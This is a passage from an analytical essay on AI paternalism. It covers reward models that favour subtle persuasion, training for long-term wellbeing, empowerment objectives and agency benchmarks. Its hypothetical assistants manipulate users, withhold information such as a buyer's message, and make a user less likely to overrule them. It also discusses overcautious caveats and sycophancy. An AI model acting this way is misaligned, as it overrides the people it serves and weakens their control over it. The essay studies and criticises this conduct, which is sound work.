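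The chatbot also worked from fixed instructions and did not learn from the results. A system trained on people's reactions could learn what works on each of them, as the chatbot trained by Williams and colleagues did with its simulated users. Such training might favour subtle persuasion. When Velez and colleagues gave an open-source reward model subtle and openly persuasive replies to the same messages, it scored the subtle ones 0.41 standard deviations higher. Training on those scores would reward a system that was already trying to persuade people for doing so subtly, but the scores do not show that it would reward persuasion itself.

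An assistant may not need to steer people discreetly, because they increasingly ask AI to make personal judgements for them. Most participants in the British study said they had followed its advice. An assistant aiming to keep its owner in his flat could wait for him to ask whether he should move, then give him a long, well-informed answer. He would know he was hearing an opinion, but he might not know that the assistant had chosen its facts to keep him there.

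People can also stop wanting something without being persuaded. Elster's fox stopped wanting the grapes because he could not reach them. The persuasion experiments left people's options unchanged, so they provide little evidence about what happens when an assistant keeps someone's nephew away for a year.

The trial that took ChatGPT away did remove an option, but only for two weeks. Afterwards, people in the fourteen-day group reported using AI less than the other participants, although ChatGPT's records showed no significant difference. They may have found that they preferred life with less AI, or they may have got used to doing without it, and their answers would be the same either way.

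## Does training for long-term wellbeing solve the problem or deepen it?

A student may rate a chatbot highly for doing her homework, then fail the exam weeks later. The obvious remedy is for developers to wait and see how people are doing before rewarding a system. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want chatbot companies to offer at least one opt-in mode trained and tested for users' long-term wellbeing instead of their approval of the next reply.

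Anderson and colleagues point out that good mentors and therapists earn trust partly by saying unwelcome things. In one of their examples, a user keeps asking for reassurance about someone who sends mixed romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is comforting and may be true each time. But after weeks of hearing it, the user has put off looking honestly at the situation, and ratings of individual replies don't reflect that delay.

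In the proposed mode, the user would choose the assistant's role. A concierge does what he asks, a collaborator thinks the question through with him, and a coach challenges him. If the assistant disagrees, it must briefly explain why, citing his stated goals or the evidence. He can then overrule it, change the goal or switch roles. Anderson and colleagues would keep ordinary approval as the target for tasks such as coding and summarizing.

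### Scoring what happens afterwards

Developers would ask willing users, days or weeks later, whether they regretted a decision or had made progress towards a goal. They could also use established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale. At first developers would use the answers only to test the system, and they would train on them once they had checked that they measured something real.

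A delayed answer doesn't show which reply was responsible for the outcome, so Anderson and colleagues suggest three kinds of signal, each needing more resources than the last. The first scores each reply for features that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as helping a person tolerate uncertainty. The second uses another model to predict from an unfinished conversation how things will turn out. The third compares whole conversations by how people felt about them later.

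The prediction model works best if developers reward each reply for the change it makes to the predicted outcome, V:

reward for a reply = V(after) − V(before).

Suppose predicted life satisfaction starts at 5.0, drops to 4.6 when the assistant tells the user a hard truth, then rises to 5.8 and 6.5. The rewards are −0.4, 1.2 and 0.7, which add up to 1.5. The middle predictions always cancel, leaving

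total reward = V(end) − V(start).

The system can therefore upset someone without a net penalty if he ends up better off. But the cancelling also means that this method, a simple case of potential-based shaping, does not change which behaviour scores highest. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that it helps with assigning credit but not with specifying the goal. If the best-scoring policy is to talk a client out of wanting a house, shaping will only help the system find that policy sooner.

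### One aim or many?

Designers had been working on similar ideas for some years. *Positive AI* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2024) described AI products as networks of feedback loops and proposed directing them all towards "a singular, overarching aim: enhancing wellbeing". The designers of a video service, for example, would work out what wellbeing means for its viewers, measure it continuously, change the service and check whether viewers were doing better.

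They also thought it "impossible (and ill-advised)" to reduce wellbeing to a single metric, because its parts compete. A social network that pushes people to meet more often may strengthen their friendships but leave them less free to spend their time as they like. Life satisfaction also hardly changes from week to week, while software companies adjust their systems constantly, so the adjustments tend to follow momentary pleasure. For example, a viewer may enjoy one more episode at midnight but regret it the next morning.

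*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), written by a group that includes researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argues that AI should support human flourishing. But it warns against systems that treat wellbeing "as a single objective to maximize", because people should direct their own lives. It contrasts "consented guidance", in which people authorize a system to help them act on their own higher goals, with "technocratic imposition", in which someone else defines or enforces those goals. It also says that people who only want a system to follow instructions should be able to have one.

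The old man's assistant is on the wrong side of this distinction. But Laukkonen and colleagues also want models to learn to "resist short-term preferences" that conflict with a user's stated long-term goals, and they suggest that an assistant could use its memory to put lasting projects ahead of impulsive requests. The assistant would have to judge which wants are impulsive. If the old man said five years ago that he wanted a quiet life, his talk of the coast may look like a whim, though he may have thought about it more carefully than anything else he has said since. Laukkonen and colleagues ask when an AI may resist what a person says he wants, but they leave the question open.

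### How a better measure could produce a better guardian

Carroll and colleagues showed that a longer horizon lets a system learn more kinds of influence. An assistant trained to maximize the old man's satisfaction a year later can raise its score by influencing his friendships, home, habits and ambitions, just as the client's assistant gained most by lowering her hopes of a house.

Asking people to opt in does not prevent this, because agreeing to a goal does not mean agreeing to every way of reaching it. A man might ask for help to live well without agreeing to lose contact with his nephew. Requiring the assistant to state its reasons protects him better, since it would have to tell him that it was discouraging the visits. But Anderson and colleagues require reasons only when the assistant pushes back, so the requirement would not apply if it simply never mentioned an invitation. Developers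 could also score his contact with family separately, so that reducing it would lower the assistant's score, but they would have to do the same for everything else he might care about.

A long-term score also gives the assistant a reason to discount the user's objections. When training rewards approval, any protest immediately counts against the assistant, sensible or not, but when it rewards next year's wellbeing, a later gain may outweigh the protest. Anderson and colleagues compare a good assistant to a therapist, a mentor, and a parent who refuses a child sweets. Of these, only the parent can enforce the refusal, whereas a protégé can go ahead with an idea the mentor calls bad.

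The user's right to overrule the assistant is meant to keep it in the role of a mentor. This works well for a chatbot that only gives advice, because the user can simply ignore it, but less well for an assistant that has the user's passwords and answers their phone. Momentary approval has its faults, but it also gives people a quick way to complain that a system is bossing them around. Anderson and colleagues would preserve this option by leaving the ordinary mode as the default, but a company that switched all its training to long-term wellbeing would lose it.

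Finally, a system cannot learn whether it improved someone's year without learning what else happened that year. Van der Maden and colleagues give the example of a teenager whose eating habits change. Her Instagram feed may be responsible, or she may have gone through a breakup or started a fitness programme. Instagram would need to know about such events to tell whether its feed was the cause. It could ask her, but people tire of questions, and what they do on a platform does not reliably show how they feel.

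Anderson and colleagues propose that the assistant watch for patterns such as repeated requests for reassurance, growing distress, lost sleep and reliance on it for ordinary decisions. It would then slow the conversation down, name the pattern and ask whether the user wanted a different mode. Checking for reliance is a safeguard against wardship that approval ratings don't include. But the same monitoring would also show when a person was lonely, tired or easy to persuade.

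Opting in is most useful here, because people who decline can avoid this monitoring. But it does not protect the nephew, who never agreed to anything and whose calls are in the records too. In reply to the privacy objection, Anderson and colleagues say that companies already train on measures such as engagement, which may affect people's lives without anyone checking how. They want to collect as little data as possible, with consent. They also admit that a mode's name, description and default settings can steer people towards it, so they want someone to audit those choices.

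### When saying no lowers the score

Suppose the assistant predicts that the old man will rate his life 7 out of 10 next year if he stays in his flat, and 5 if he moves to the coast. It advises him to stay, and he overrules it with probability *p*. Its expected score is

7(1 − p) + 5p = 7 − 2p.

If there is a 50 per cent chance that he overrules the assistant, its expected value is 6. Reducing that chance to 10 per cent raises the expected value to 6.8. This gives the assistant the incentive Clark described to make a veto less likely, which it can do without touching the button. For example, it could bring up the move only when he is tired, or show him every news story about coastal flooding.

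Developers could instead give the assistant a fixed score, *v*, whenever he overrules it. Its expected score would then be

7 + p(v − 7).

If *v* is below 7, the assistant still gains by preventing him from overruling it, and if *v* is above 7, it gains by provoking him to overrule it, for example by objecting to things it knows he will insist on. It gains nothing either way only when *v* is exactly 7. Researchers have proposed similar compensation for machines with shutdown buttons.

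But nobody can check the 7, because it forecasts a life that the man decided not to lead. An assistant that receives 7 however the move goes also has no incentive to help him find a doctor or meet his new neighbours. Developers could score that help as a separate task, but they would then have to make sure that the assistant did not gain by creating new tasks.

Anderson and colleagues do not explain how training should score a user who overrules the assistant, but they want developers to treat a user's agency as a separate target and set explicit limits on manipulation. That would help if anyone could reliably measure agency and manipulation. Outside auditors could at least track how often people overrule their assistants. If a man overruled his assistant every week in his first year and never in his third, the advice might have improved or he might have stopped resisting, and the auditors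 would have to talk to him to find out which.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic do

OpenAI said in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) that it cared less about time spent in ChatGPT than about whether people left "having done what you came for". It was also improving how it measured long-term usefulness. If a user asked whether to break up with a boyfriend, ChatGPT was supposed to ask questions and weigh the pros and cons without giving an answer. OpenAI called this "guiding—not deciding". ChatGPT also began suggesting breaks during long sessions, and users could decline them.

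However, OpenAI still tracked whether people came back daily, weekly or monthly as a sign that ChatGPT was useful. A man who could no longer pay a bill without it would also come back every day. OpenAI also tested itself by whether it would feel reassured "if someone we love turned to ChatGPT for support". That test is humane for someone in trouble, but it depends on how the person's guardians would feel. A worried relative might be very reassured by an assistant that kept the old man away from the coast.

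A month later, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that the company would soon move some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, which spends longer working out a reply. The switch would happen "regardless of which model a person first selected". OpenAI was also convening experts to help it define and measure wellbeing.

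The tests began in late September. TechCrunch's *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system, parental controls on ChatGPT* (Bellan, 2025) reported that they followed numerous incidents in which ChatGPT models had validated users' delusions. OpenAI was also facing a lawsuit over the suicide of a teenage boy who had talked to ChatGPT for months. Users' reactions were mixed. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, acknowledged "strong reactions" in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025). He said that the system might switch models when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", that it decided this message by message, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked.

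Some users already cared a great deal about which model they used. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had brought back GPT-4o for pro users in August after complaints about its successor, GPT-5, and about a general router that chose between models for reasons unrelated to safety.

Safety routing was mildly paternalistic because it overrode adults' choice of model for their own good. It was not wardship, since they could still say what they liked and take the conversation elsewhere, and the replacement model may well have given them better answers. But it did not meet Anderson and colleagues' standards, because users had not opted in and OpenAI promised to identify the model only to those who asked.

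On 11 December, OpenAI stopped switching models automatically for people on its free plan and on Go, a cheaper paid plan. It did this to save money, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. Storyboard18 (2025) reported that the change also ended the routing of sensitive conversations, which OpenAI said its newer default model could now handle. If it can, this is a better solution than routing, because users get careful answers without anyone overriding their choice of model.

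OpenAI said in *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) that its March update reflected user feedback and reduced "unnecessary dead ends, caveats" and overly declarative phrasing. Here users' momentary approval seems to have worked against paternalism, since people who disliked the chatbot's cautions got fewer of them. The same pressure could also remove a warning that somebody needed.

Anthropic describes users differently in the new constitution for Claude it published in January 2026, which says Claude should speak frankly and treat people as "intelligent adults capable of deciding what is good for them". Claude uses this document to help write and rank its own training examples, so the description should affect how it behaves. Anthropic warned that Claude might not always live up to the constitution.

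Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what to do in their own lives. An automated grader found sycophancy in 9 per cent of them, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships. The rate was 18 per cent when users pushed back, compared with 9 per cent when they did not. Anthropic then created practice conversations in which users argued with Claude and had another copy of Claude grade the replies against the constitution. The next model, Opus 4.7, was sycophantic about half as often as its predecessor in relationship conversations, although other training changes may have contributed.

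This resembles the easiest to collect of Anderson and colleagues' signals, because it scores replies without waiting to see how anyone's life turns out. It also teaches a model to hold its position when a user objects, which a guardian needs to be able to do. The grader counted holding a position as evidence against sycophancy. That is reasonable when a user wants Claude to agree that his absent partner is cruel, but it would be a mistake if he had heard the arguments against selling his flat and told Claude to go ahead with the sale. Claude can keep its opinion in both cases, but in the second it should do as he asks.

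Anthropic says good guidance should also preserve people's autonomy, and it has begun monitoring whether Claude's does. It has not yet measured what people do after getting advice, but it hopes to interview them. Neither company reports in these statements training a model on how users' lives went over the following months, so the fears about long-term scores concern something the companies may do later.

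### The case for stepping in

Cass Sunstein, who defended nudges with Richard Thaler, has also written about "choice engines", AI systems that help people choose among options. As Laukkonen and colleagues describe his view, AI in a liberal democracy should help people overcome missing information and biases while respecting their dignity and freedom of choice, without assuming one conception of a good life. He opposes "silent paternalism". Governments may sometimes set requirements for public uses, but they must be open about their aims, be accountable for the results and leave users a real choice.

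Suppose the old man has to choose from sixty electricity tariffs. A choice engine with data on his electricity use could list the cheapest first, explain why, and leave the other fifty-nine below it. He probably wants to save money without becoming an expert on tariffs. The suggestion can also be tailored to him, whereas a default pension has to suit a whole workforce. It would be unreasonable to call this a loss of freedom, since he can still choose any of the sixty.

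The defence works because the engine corrects only the means to an end he already has, like Dworkin's weak paternalist. It helps less when the end itself is in doubt, as with the nephew. It also covers only single choices, not an assistant that orders every list he sees for years.

A suicidal crisis is the strongest case for acting against what someone wants at the time. The crisis may pass, but death is irreversible, and a person who survives can still change his mind. There may also be no time to reason with him, which was one of London and Heidari's conditions for overruling someone. A system that put his stated wish first would protect his freedom for a few hours but sacrifice all the freedom he might have had later.

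But an AI often cannot be sure that someone is in crisis. Suppose, using invented figures, that one in every 1,000 conversations involves a crisis, and that a detector catches 95 per cent of these but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. In a million conversations, it would flag 950 correctly and 9,990 wrongly, so more than nine in ten of the people flagged would not be in crisis. They might be writing a novel or grieving for a friend. Showing them all a helpline number does little harm, but locking their accounts or calling the police would harm thousands of people who were in no danger.

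A measure Anthropic described in December 2025 fits this reasoning. When a small model detects signs of suicide risk or self-harm in a Claude.ai conversation, including in fiction, a banner offers a helpline, a chat with a trained professional or local services. Anthropic also trains Claude to respond with compassion and direct people to human help. Because the banner adds options without removing any, it needs much less justification than a system that takes over people's decisions.

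How narrow the exception is depends on how a crisis is defined. A definition as broad as "sensitive and emotional topics" would cover almost anything the old man might say about his nephew. If an assistant could step in whenever he was upset, it could use the exception to run most of his life.

### Where care becomes wardship

How far ahead an assistant looks matters less than what it does when the person disagrees. Suppose the old man chooses the coach and says he wants to move to the coast. The coach can tell him that it expects him to be lonely, show him the evidence on both sides and ask him to sleep on it. It can raise the subject again if something changes. This is care, even though he may find it annoying. If he still wants to go, the coach should help him sell the flat as competently as it would have helped him stay. It becomes his guardian if it delays the sale, hides a buyer's message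 or spends months quietly trying to change his mind.

He should also be able to change his goals without first convincing the assistant that he means it. He can ask it to hold him to a decision, as the gambler did, if he sets the terms and the time limit. The assistant should not hold him to its own theory about what he wants deep down, though it can tell him the theory and he can say it is wrong.

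He has to keep his right to refuse the assistant's help even when that help is useful. Anderson and colleagues write mainly about conversations, in which a person loses little by refusing. An assistant that manages his money and calls would also need to keep records he can read, show him what it has turned away, and keep his affairs in a state that he or someone he trusts could take over.

An assistant could reasonably act without a person's consent if serious, irreversible harm were imminent. It should do no more than the danger requires, bring in other people instead of taking charge itself, tell the person what it did, and stop when the danger has passed.

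This line leaves people free to ruin their lives slowly. A man who is drinking himself to death over ten years is not in an emergency on any particular night. An assistant that respected the line could argue with him, offer to find him help and refuse to pretend he was fine, but it could not cancel his alcohol order unless he had asked it to.

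## How can an AI be trained to increase what people can do?

The old man's assistant learned to manage him because its training rewarded signs that he was content. Developers could instead reward an assistant for how much a person's own actions determine what happens next. Researchers call this "empowerment", using the word more narrowly than usual. It can be measured without ratings or a theory of what is good for anyone, so an assistant trained on it would seem to have no reason to take over people's decisions.

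### Freedom in bits

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv defined empowerment in 2005, using the mathematics of communication. Suppose the old man presses one of several buttons in his flat, and a neighbour who can't see him tries to guess what happened next. The mutual information between his action and the outcome measures how much knowing which button he pressed would help the neighbour, on average. It is measured in bits, and one bit is enough information to settle a question with two equally likely answers. If the same thing happens whichever button he presses, knowing the button doesn't help, and the mutual information is zero.

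With A for the person's action, s for the present state of the world and S′ for a later one, the mutual information is

I(A; S′ | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s).

H stands for entropy, or uncertainty measured in bits. As *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the first term is large when many different outcomes are within reach, and the second is small when each action has a predictable result. Empowerment is the most mutual information the person could achieve by changing how often he takes each action:

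empowerment(s) = max over p(a | s) of I(A; S′ | s).

Engineers call this maximum the channel capacity. The person's actions are the message, and the world is the channel that carries it. Because empowerment is a maximum, it depends on what the person could do rather than what he usually does. In this way it resembles Sen's capabilities, since a man who never takes the train still counts as able to take it.

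Suppose the old man can reach eight towns by train, each with a different ticket. His empowerment is log₂ 8, or 3 bits.

Now suppose he can give his assistant two instructions about his nephew, to put the call through or to turn it away, and is equally likely to give either. An obedient assistant gives him 1 bit. One that does the reverse 10 per cent of the time gives him

1 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.53 bits.

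If the assistant gets one instruction in ten wrong, he loses almost half his influence. If it gets half of them wrong, he has none, because his instructions make no difference. If it reverses every instruction, he has the full bit again, provided he works out that he can get what he wants by asking for the opposite.

A guardian might also arrange the same pleasant evening whatever the old man does. He rates every evening 10 out of 10, but his empowerment is 0 bits. This guardian would get the highest possible reward if it were trained on his ratings, and none if it were trained on his empowerment.

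What a person knows can also affect their empowerment. *Active Inference* (2026) gives the example of a maze that contains cheese and an electric shock. An agent that doesn't know where each one is has 1 bit of empowerment. After it finds a cue to their positions, it has log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. In the trap, it has none. By the same reasoning, an assistant could empower the old man by telling him which bank holds his money.

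When the result of every action is certain, empowerment measures only the number of outcomes a person can reach, so it has the same fault as Pattanaik and Xu's ranking of menus. A choice among forty kinds of tea scores about 5.3 bits, while a choice about whether his nephew visits scores 1 bit.

### Clearing a path

In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) used this idea to train assistants. They imagine a person whose way down a hallway is blocked by heavy objects. A robot could carry him, or it could move the objects so that he can walk. It would have to know his destination to carry him, but not to clear the hallway.

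They tested this on a simulated grid. A simulated person headed for a goal that the assistant couldn't see, and heavy blocks stood in the way, which only the assistant could move. Du and colleagues compared an assistant that maximized the person's empowerment with others that guessed the goal from the person's movements. With four blocks hemming the person in at the centre of the grid, 100 trials gave these results:

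| What the assistant did | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Guessed between two goals, one of them right | 100% | 2.6 |
| Guessed between two goals, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Treated every square as a possible goal | 50% | 2.3 |
| Maximized empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

The guessing assistants failed when they pushed a block onto the real goal. The person then stood beside the block and waited, which gave the assistants no new clue, so they never corrected their mistake. An assistant that doesn't guess the goal can't make this error, but it took nearly twice as many steps as one that guessed well. Du and colleagues conclude that inferring the goal is better when the possible goals are few and include the right one.

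They also had 20 people play Lunar Lander, a difficult video game about landing a spacecraft. A copilot could change the players' commands but couldn't see the landing site. Calculating empowerment during play would have been too slow, so the researchers used a rough substitute. From each position, they simulated ten random sequences of moves and measured how widely the final positions varied. They rewarded the copilot for landing successfully, with a small bonus for this variation. With the bonus, players landed 33 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent without it. The copilot had learned to steady the craft without being told to. The players found parts of the task easier, but their ratings of how much control they felt were not significantly higher after correction for the number of questions.

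When the bonus was too large, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered. The pilot wanted to land at one particular site, but hovering kept many sites within reach, and landing would have given up all the others.

### Learning by watching

Du and colleagues' method needs a simulator of the environment and a list of the person's possible actions. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques wanted a helper that could learn by observation. In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (2021), they rewarded the helper based on how much "choice" another agent, the leader, had. In the simplest version, choice is the number of states the leader can reach within n steps.

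In one test, the leader wanted an apple behind a door that stayed open only while the helper stood on a switch. A helper that looked far enough ahead learned to stand on it. In another test, the apple was at the far end of a corridor with no other exit. The leader would have few places to go next from there, so a helper that looked only a short way ahead blocked the entrance. When the helper looked further ahead and gave later steps more weight, it moved aside.

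Du and colleagues' method did worse. It opened the door only with a horizon of 3 steps and blocked the corridor with horizons of 3 and 12, so none of the three horizons tried worked in both tests. Franzmeyer and colleagues suspect that the method's rough substitute for empowerment partly measured the helper's own empowerment.

In a game of tag, three of the helpers trained to increase the leader's choice protected the leader better than helpers trained directly on its reward. This is probably because the leader's reward changed mainly when someone caught it, while the choice available to it changed at every step.

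For the larger games, though, they simplified the measure to the uncertainty about the leader's next action. This takes little computation, but it can't distinguish a person with many good options from one who can't make up his mind. If the old man were certain he wanted to move to the coast, his next action would be easy to predict, so by this measure he would have almost no choice.

### Making the measure learnable

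In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) estimate empowerment in more complicated settings by training two models. One predicts later states from the present situation and the person's latest action, and the other predicts them without that action. Suppose the first gives a probability of 0.8 to what later happens, and the second gives it 0.2. The person's action made that outcome four times as likely, so the assistant receives a reward of log₂ 4, or 2 bits. Training then favours behaviour that makes the person's actions have more effect, now and later.

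On Du and colleagues' grid, the new method did about as well as the old one when there were two blocks and much better when there were more. In Overcooked, the soup-making game that Carroll and colleagues also used, it scored 91 in a cramped kitchen, compared with 69 for an assistant that acted randomly, 39 for one that inferred its partner's reward, and 5 for Du and colleagues' method. In another kitchen, the assistant learned to wait until its partner had put an onion in a pot and then add one to the same pot, even though a second pot was nearly full. The partner was a program that imitated human players, not a real person.

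To make the measure learnable, Myers and colleagues had to drop the maximum and calculate the information in what the person actually does, which they call effective empowerment. An option the person never uses therefore adds nothing. If the old man has given up ringing his nephew, an assistant could disconnect the line without lowering his effective empowerment. So the problem of adaptive preferences recurs, even though the measure doesn't include preferences.

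Myers and colleagues also proved a link between this measure and what people want. If E is effective empowerment and J is the person's average reward, then

√E ≤ (β/e) · J,

where β describes how reliably the person picks better actions and e is about 2.718. Raising E therefore raises a guaranteed minimum for J. The proof assumes that the person usually prefers better actions, that every state is reachable given enough time, and that the assistant looks far enough ahead. It also assumes that the person's possible goals are spread evenly over all the states the world could be in. J is an average over those goals, so the guarantee is not about what any particular person wants.

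The last assumption is strong, because people care about very few of the differences they could make. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example where it fails. A person has four possible goals and three moves. One robot lets him reach any of the goals, while another blocks them all and gives him seven switches that affect nothing he cares about. Training for empowerment would favour the robot with the switches. With that robot, he can flip one switch or none at each move, which gives 8³ = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. With the helpful robot, he can reach one of four goals at one of three moments, or reach none, which gives 13 histories, or about 3.7 bits.

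This version of empowerment counts whole histories, not just final states. The researchers designed the example to make the measure fail, but a phone full of settings is similar to a board of switches. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) instead measure power by the goals people can attain.

### A coding assistant that knows when to stop

Many programmers use assistants that suggest code as they type. A long suggestion often starts well but then relies on a wrong assumption, which the programmer has to find and fix. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers et al., 2025) describes an attempt to train an assistant that ends its suggestions before that point.

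They took finished programs and cut each one off at a random point. A language model then estimated how likely the rest of the program was, token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). The assistant learned to write the longest continuation for which

−log₂(probability of the whole continuation) < η,

and then to stop. The threshold η is in bits. Suppose it is 1 and the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3:

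| Token | Its probability | Probability of everything up to it | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| Second | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.30 |
| Third | 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Fourth | 0.3 | 0.19 | 2.36 |

The assistant learns to write three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer, who may have a choice to make there. Because the rule adds up bits across tokens, it would also stop the assistant after six tokens in a run where each has a probability of 0.9, even though the programmer has nothing in particular to decide at that point.

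The connection with empowerment is an inequality. The programmer's next token can't carry more information about the later program than there is uncertainty about the token itself:

I(next token; later text) ≤ H(next token).

When a token is easy to predict, typing it gives the programmer little influence, so the assistant may as well type it and leave the programmer the parts that are hard to predict.

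The inequality works in only one direction. The name a programmer gives a variable is hard to predict but usually makes no difference to what the program does. A more serious problem is that a choice can matter a great deal even when it carries little information. Saying "I do" at a wedding is very predictable, but people don't want an assistant to say it for them. Predictability is a decent sign that a choice is unimportant in routine code, but a much worse one in decisions about someone's life.

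### Testing the coding assistant

Ellis and colleagues first tested the method with a language model playing the programmer. This simulated programmer could accept or reject each suggestion and then write up to ten tokens of its own. On 554 competitive programming problems, its success rate was on average 192 per cent higher with assistants trained this way than with assistants given one kind of ordinary training on the same programs. With Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the assistant, the success rate was more than double that of the best alternative. The programs used for training were a language model's attempted solutions, and the researchers had not removed the incorrect ones.

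The simulation also showed why acceptance is a poor measure of help. An untrained assistant limited to ten tokens had its suggestions accepted about as often in some comparisons, but fewer of the resulting programs worked. The researchers therefore added a score that counts only correct programs and multiplies each by

0.999^(0.1 × tokens read + 0.5 × tokens written).

A correct program scores about 0.87 if the programmer read 400 tokens and wrote 200. The score is a sensible measure of effort saved but an odd measure of human power, because each token the programmer writes lowers it. An assistant that wrote a correct program by itself would lose points only for what the programmer had to read.

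Then 18 people tried two assistants on a Python problem, without knowing which was which. One was the trained Llama model, and the other was the same model without the training, limited to 20 tokens. Participants worked alone for 25 minutes and with each assistant for 15 minutes.

| Measure | Trained for empowerment | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Share who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
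| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The trained assistant made 38 per cent fewer suggestions, and people accepted them at a 31 per cent higher rate. Each person therefore probably accepted slightly fewer suggestions from it, around 17 compared with 21. Fourteen of the 18 people preferred the trained assistant, which would happen by chance about 1.5 per cent of the time if the two were equally good. Eleven found its suggestions more relevant, which could easily be chance.

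The study used a different assistant from the one in the simulation. The simulation's threshold was 0.32 bits, which stops a continuation once its probability falls below about 80 per cent. The study's threshold, chosen after a pilot, was 4 bits, which lets a continuation run until its probability falls below about 6 per cent. With the four tokens above, the first assistant would learn to stop after two, and the second would write all four, including the one that was supposed to be the programmer's choice. People may have liked the study's assistant because it interrupted them less, whether or not it left them the important decisions.

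The results also mostly show what people liked and accepted. Ellis and colleagues did not train the assistant on those reactions, so it can't have learned to win approval, and people's preference for it is better evidence than a high rating for a model trained on ratings. But the preference is still a welfare signal, and the study did not test whether participants could program any better without help. Any improvement would have been hard to detect after 15 minutes. Shen and Tamkin's programmers enjoyed their tasks with an AI assistant and then did worse on the quiz. Beginners may need to practise writing routine code themselves.

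Ellis and colleagues expect the approach to work for writing and for using apps. They also suggest that an agent could work out when a person would predictably take some action and take it automatically. This could start to remove the control that the method is meant to give people. A programmer sees each suggestion and can reject it, but the old man might never see an action that his assistant took for him. The assistant would begin by paying his monthly bills and go on to turn down the kinds of invitations he usually declines. These actions are easy to predict and make up much of his day.

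### Scoring support for human agency

Other researchers have built tests of how far today's chatbots support people's control over their own lives. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, define agency as a person's capacity to shape their future willfully by acting. They tested 25 models on six kinds of behaviour, with 500 simulated requests for each:

| Behaviour | What the model faces | Average score |
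|---|---|---|
| Avoiding value manipulation | A user who puts an odd value, such as a love of palindromes, ahead of money | 42.1% |
| Correcting misinformation | A dense paragraph with one false claim in it | 39.6% |
| Deferring important decisions | A user who will do whatever the model decides about, say, quitting a job | 39.2% |
| Encouraging learning | A student who wants guidance but not the answer | 33.5% |
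| Maintaining social boundaries | A user who wants the model as, for example, a romantic partner | 33.0% |
| Asking clarifying questions | A request that leaves out something crucial | 24.2% |

Another model, OpenAI's o3, marked each reply by subtracting points from 10. In one test, a statistics student asked each model to help them understand a result "without directly explaining it". Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked guiding questions, suggested an experiment and scored 10. Claude 3 Haiku explained the answer and scored 0.

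Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding value manipulation, where they scored 25.1 per cent. Steering someone who loves palindromes towards the better-paid option is a minor form of guardianship, because it replaces what he cares about with what most people would want for him. Anthropic's models also scored highest for leaving important decisions to the user, at 59.5 per cent, compared with 17.8 per cent for xAI's. Across all the models, the typical reply expressed reluctance to decide for the user but still made a recommendation.

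A low score is sometimes justified. A tired adult who asks a chatbot to choose between two jobs may know what he is doing, and a model that refuses is overruling him for the sake of his agency. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that people will disagree about such cases, and their data supports this. They had 468 people score 900 of the replies. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, individuals' agreement with the average of the others was only 0.32, while o3's agreement with the human average was 0.58.

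The scores also don't rise steadily as models improve. Claude 3.5 models scored around 90 per cent for maintaining social boundaries, while Claude 4 models scored between 12 and 24 per cent. Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers against treating the benchmark's scores as targets. A model trained to ask clarifying questions could learn to ask them when nothing was unclear.

Their tests consist of single requests to models no newer than GPT-5. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) ran conversations of up to six turns with ten newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. In one scenario, a learner choosing between two courses presses the model for a direct recommendation and mentions the enrolment deadline. To pass, the model has to invite the learner to reason about the courses, not just compare them itself.

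On agency and purpose, the models showed the helpful behaviour in 56.0 per cent of conversations and avoided the harmful one in 43.9 per cent. For learning and skills, the figures were 45.9 and 16.3 per cent, the lowest of any subject. One model took over the data analysis and interpretation for a simulated student's psychology paper. The simulated users deliberately pushed hard, so these rates measure how models behave under pressure, not how often ordinary users meet the problem. Much of the "harm" was help that the user had demanded, and training on people's approval would tend to reward a model for giving it.

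Neither benchmark measures what real people can do after an assistant has helped them. Sharma and colleagues want benchmarks for empowering behaviour, and suggest that assistants check in with users from time to time. *ComBodied Agents* (2026) proposes evaluating whether repeated help leaves a person more, equally or less capable of acting alone. One possible warning sign it gives is that the person makes fewer attempts to do things himself. But someone who has stopped reading maps may still be able to use one, so researchers would sometimes have to test people without the assistant.

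## Would an AI that maximizes human power also end up managing people?

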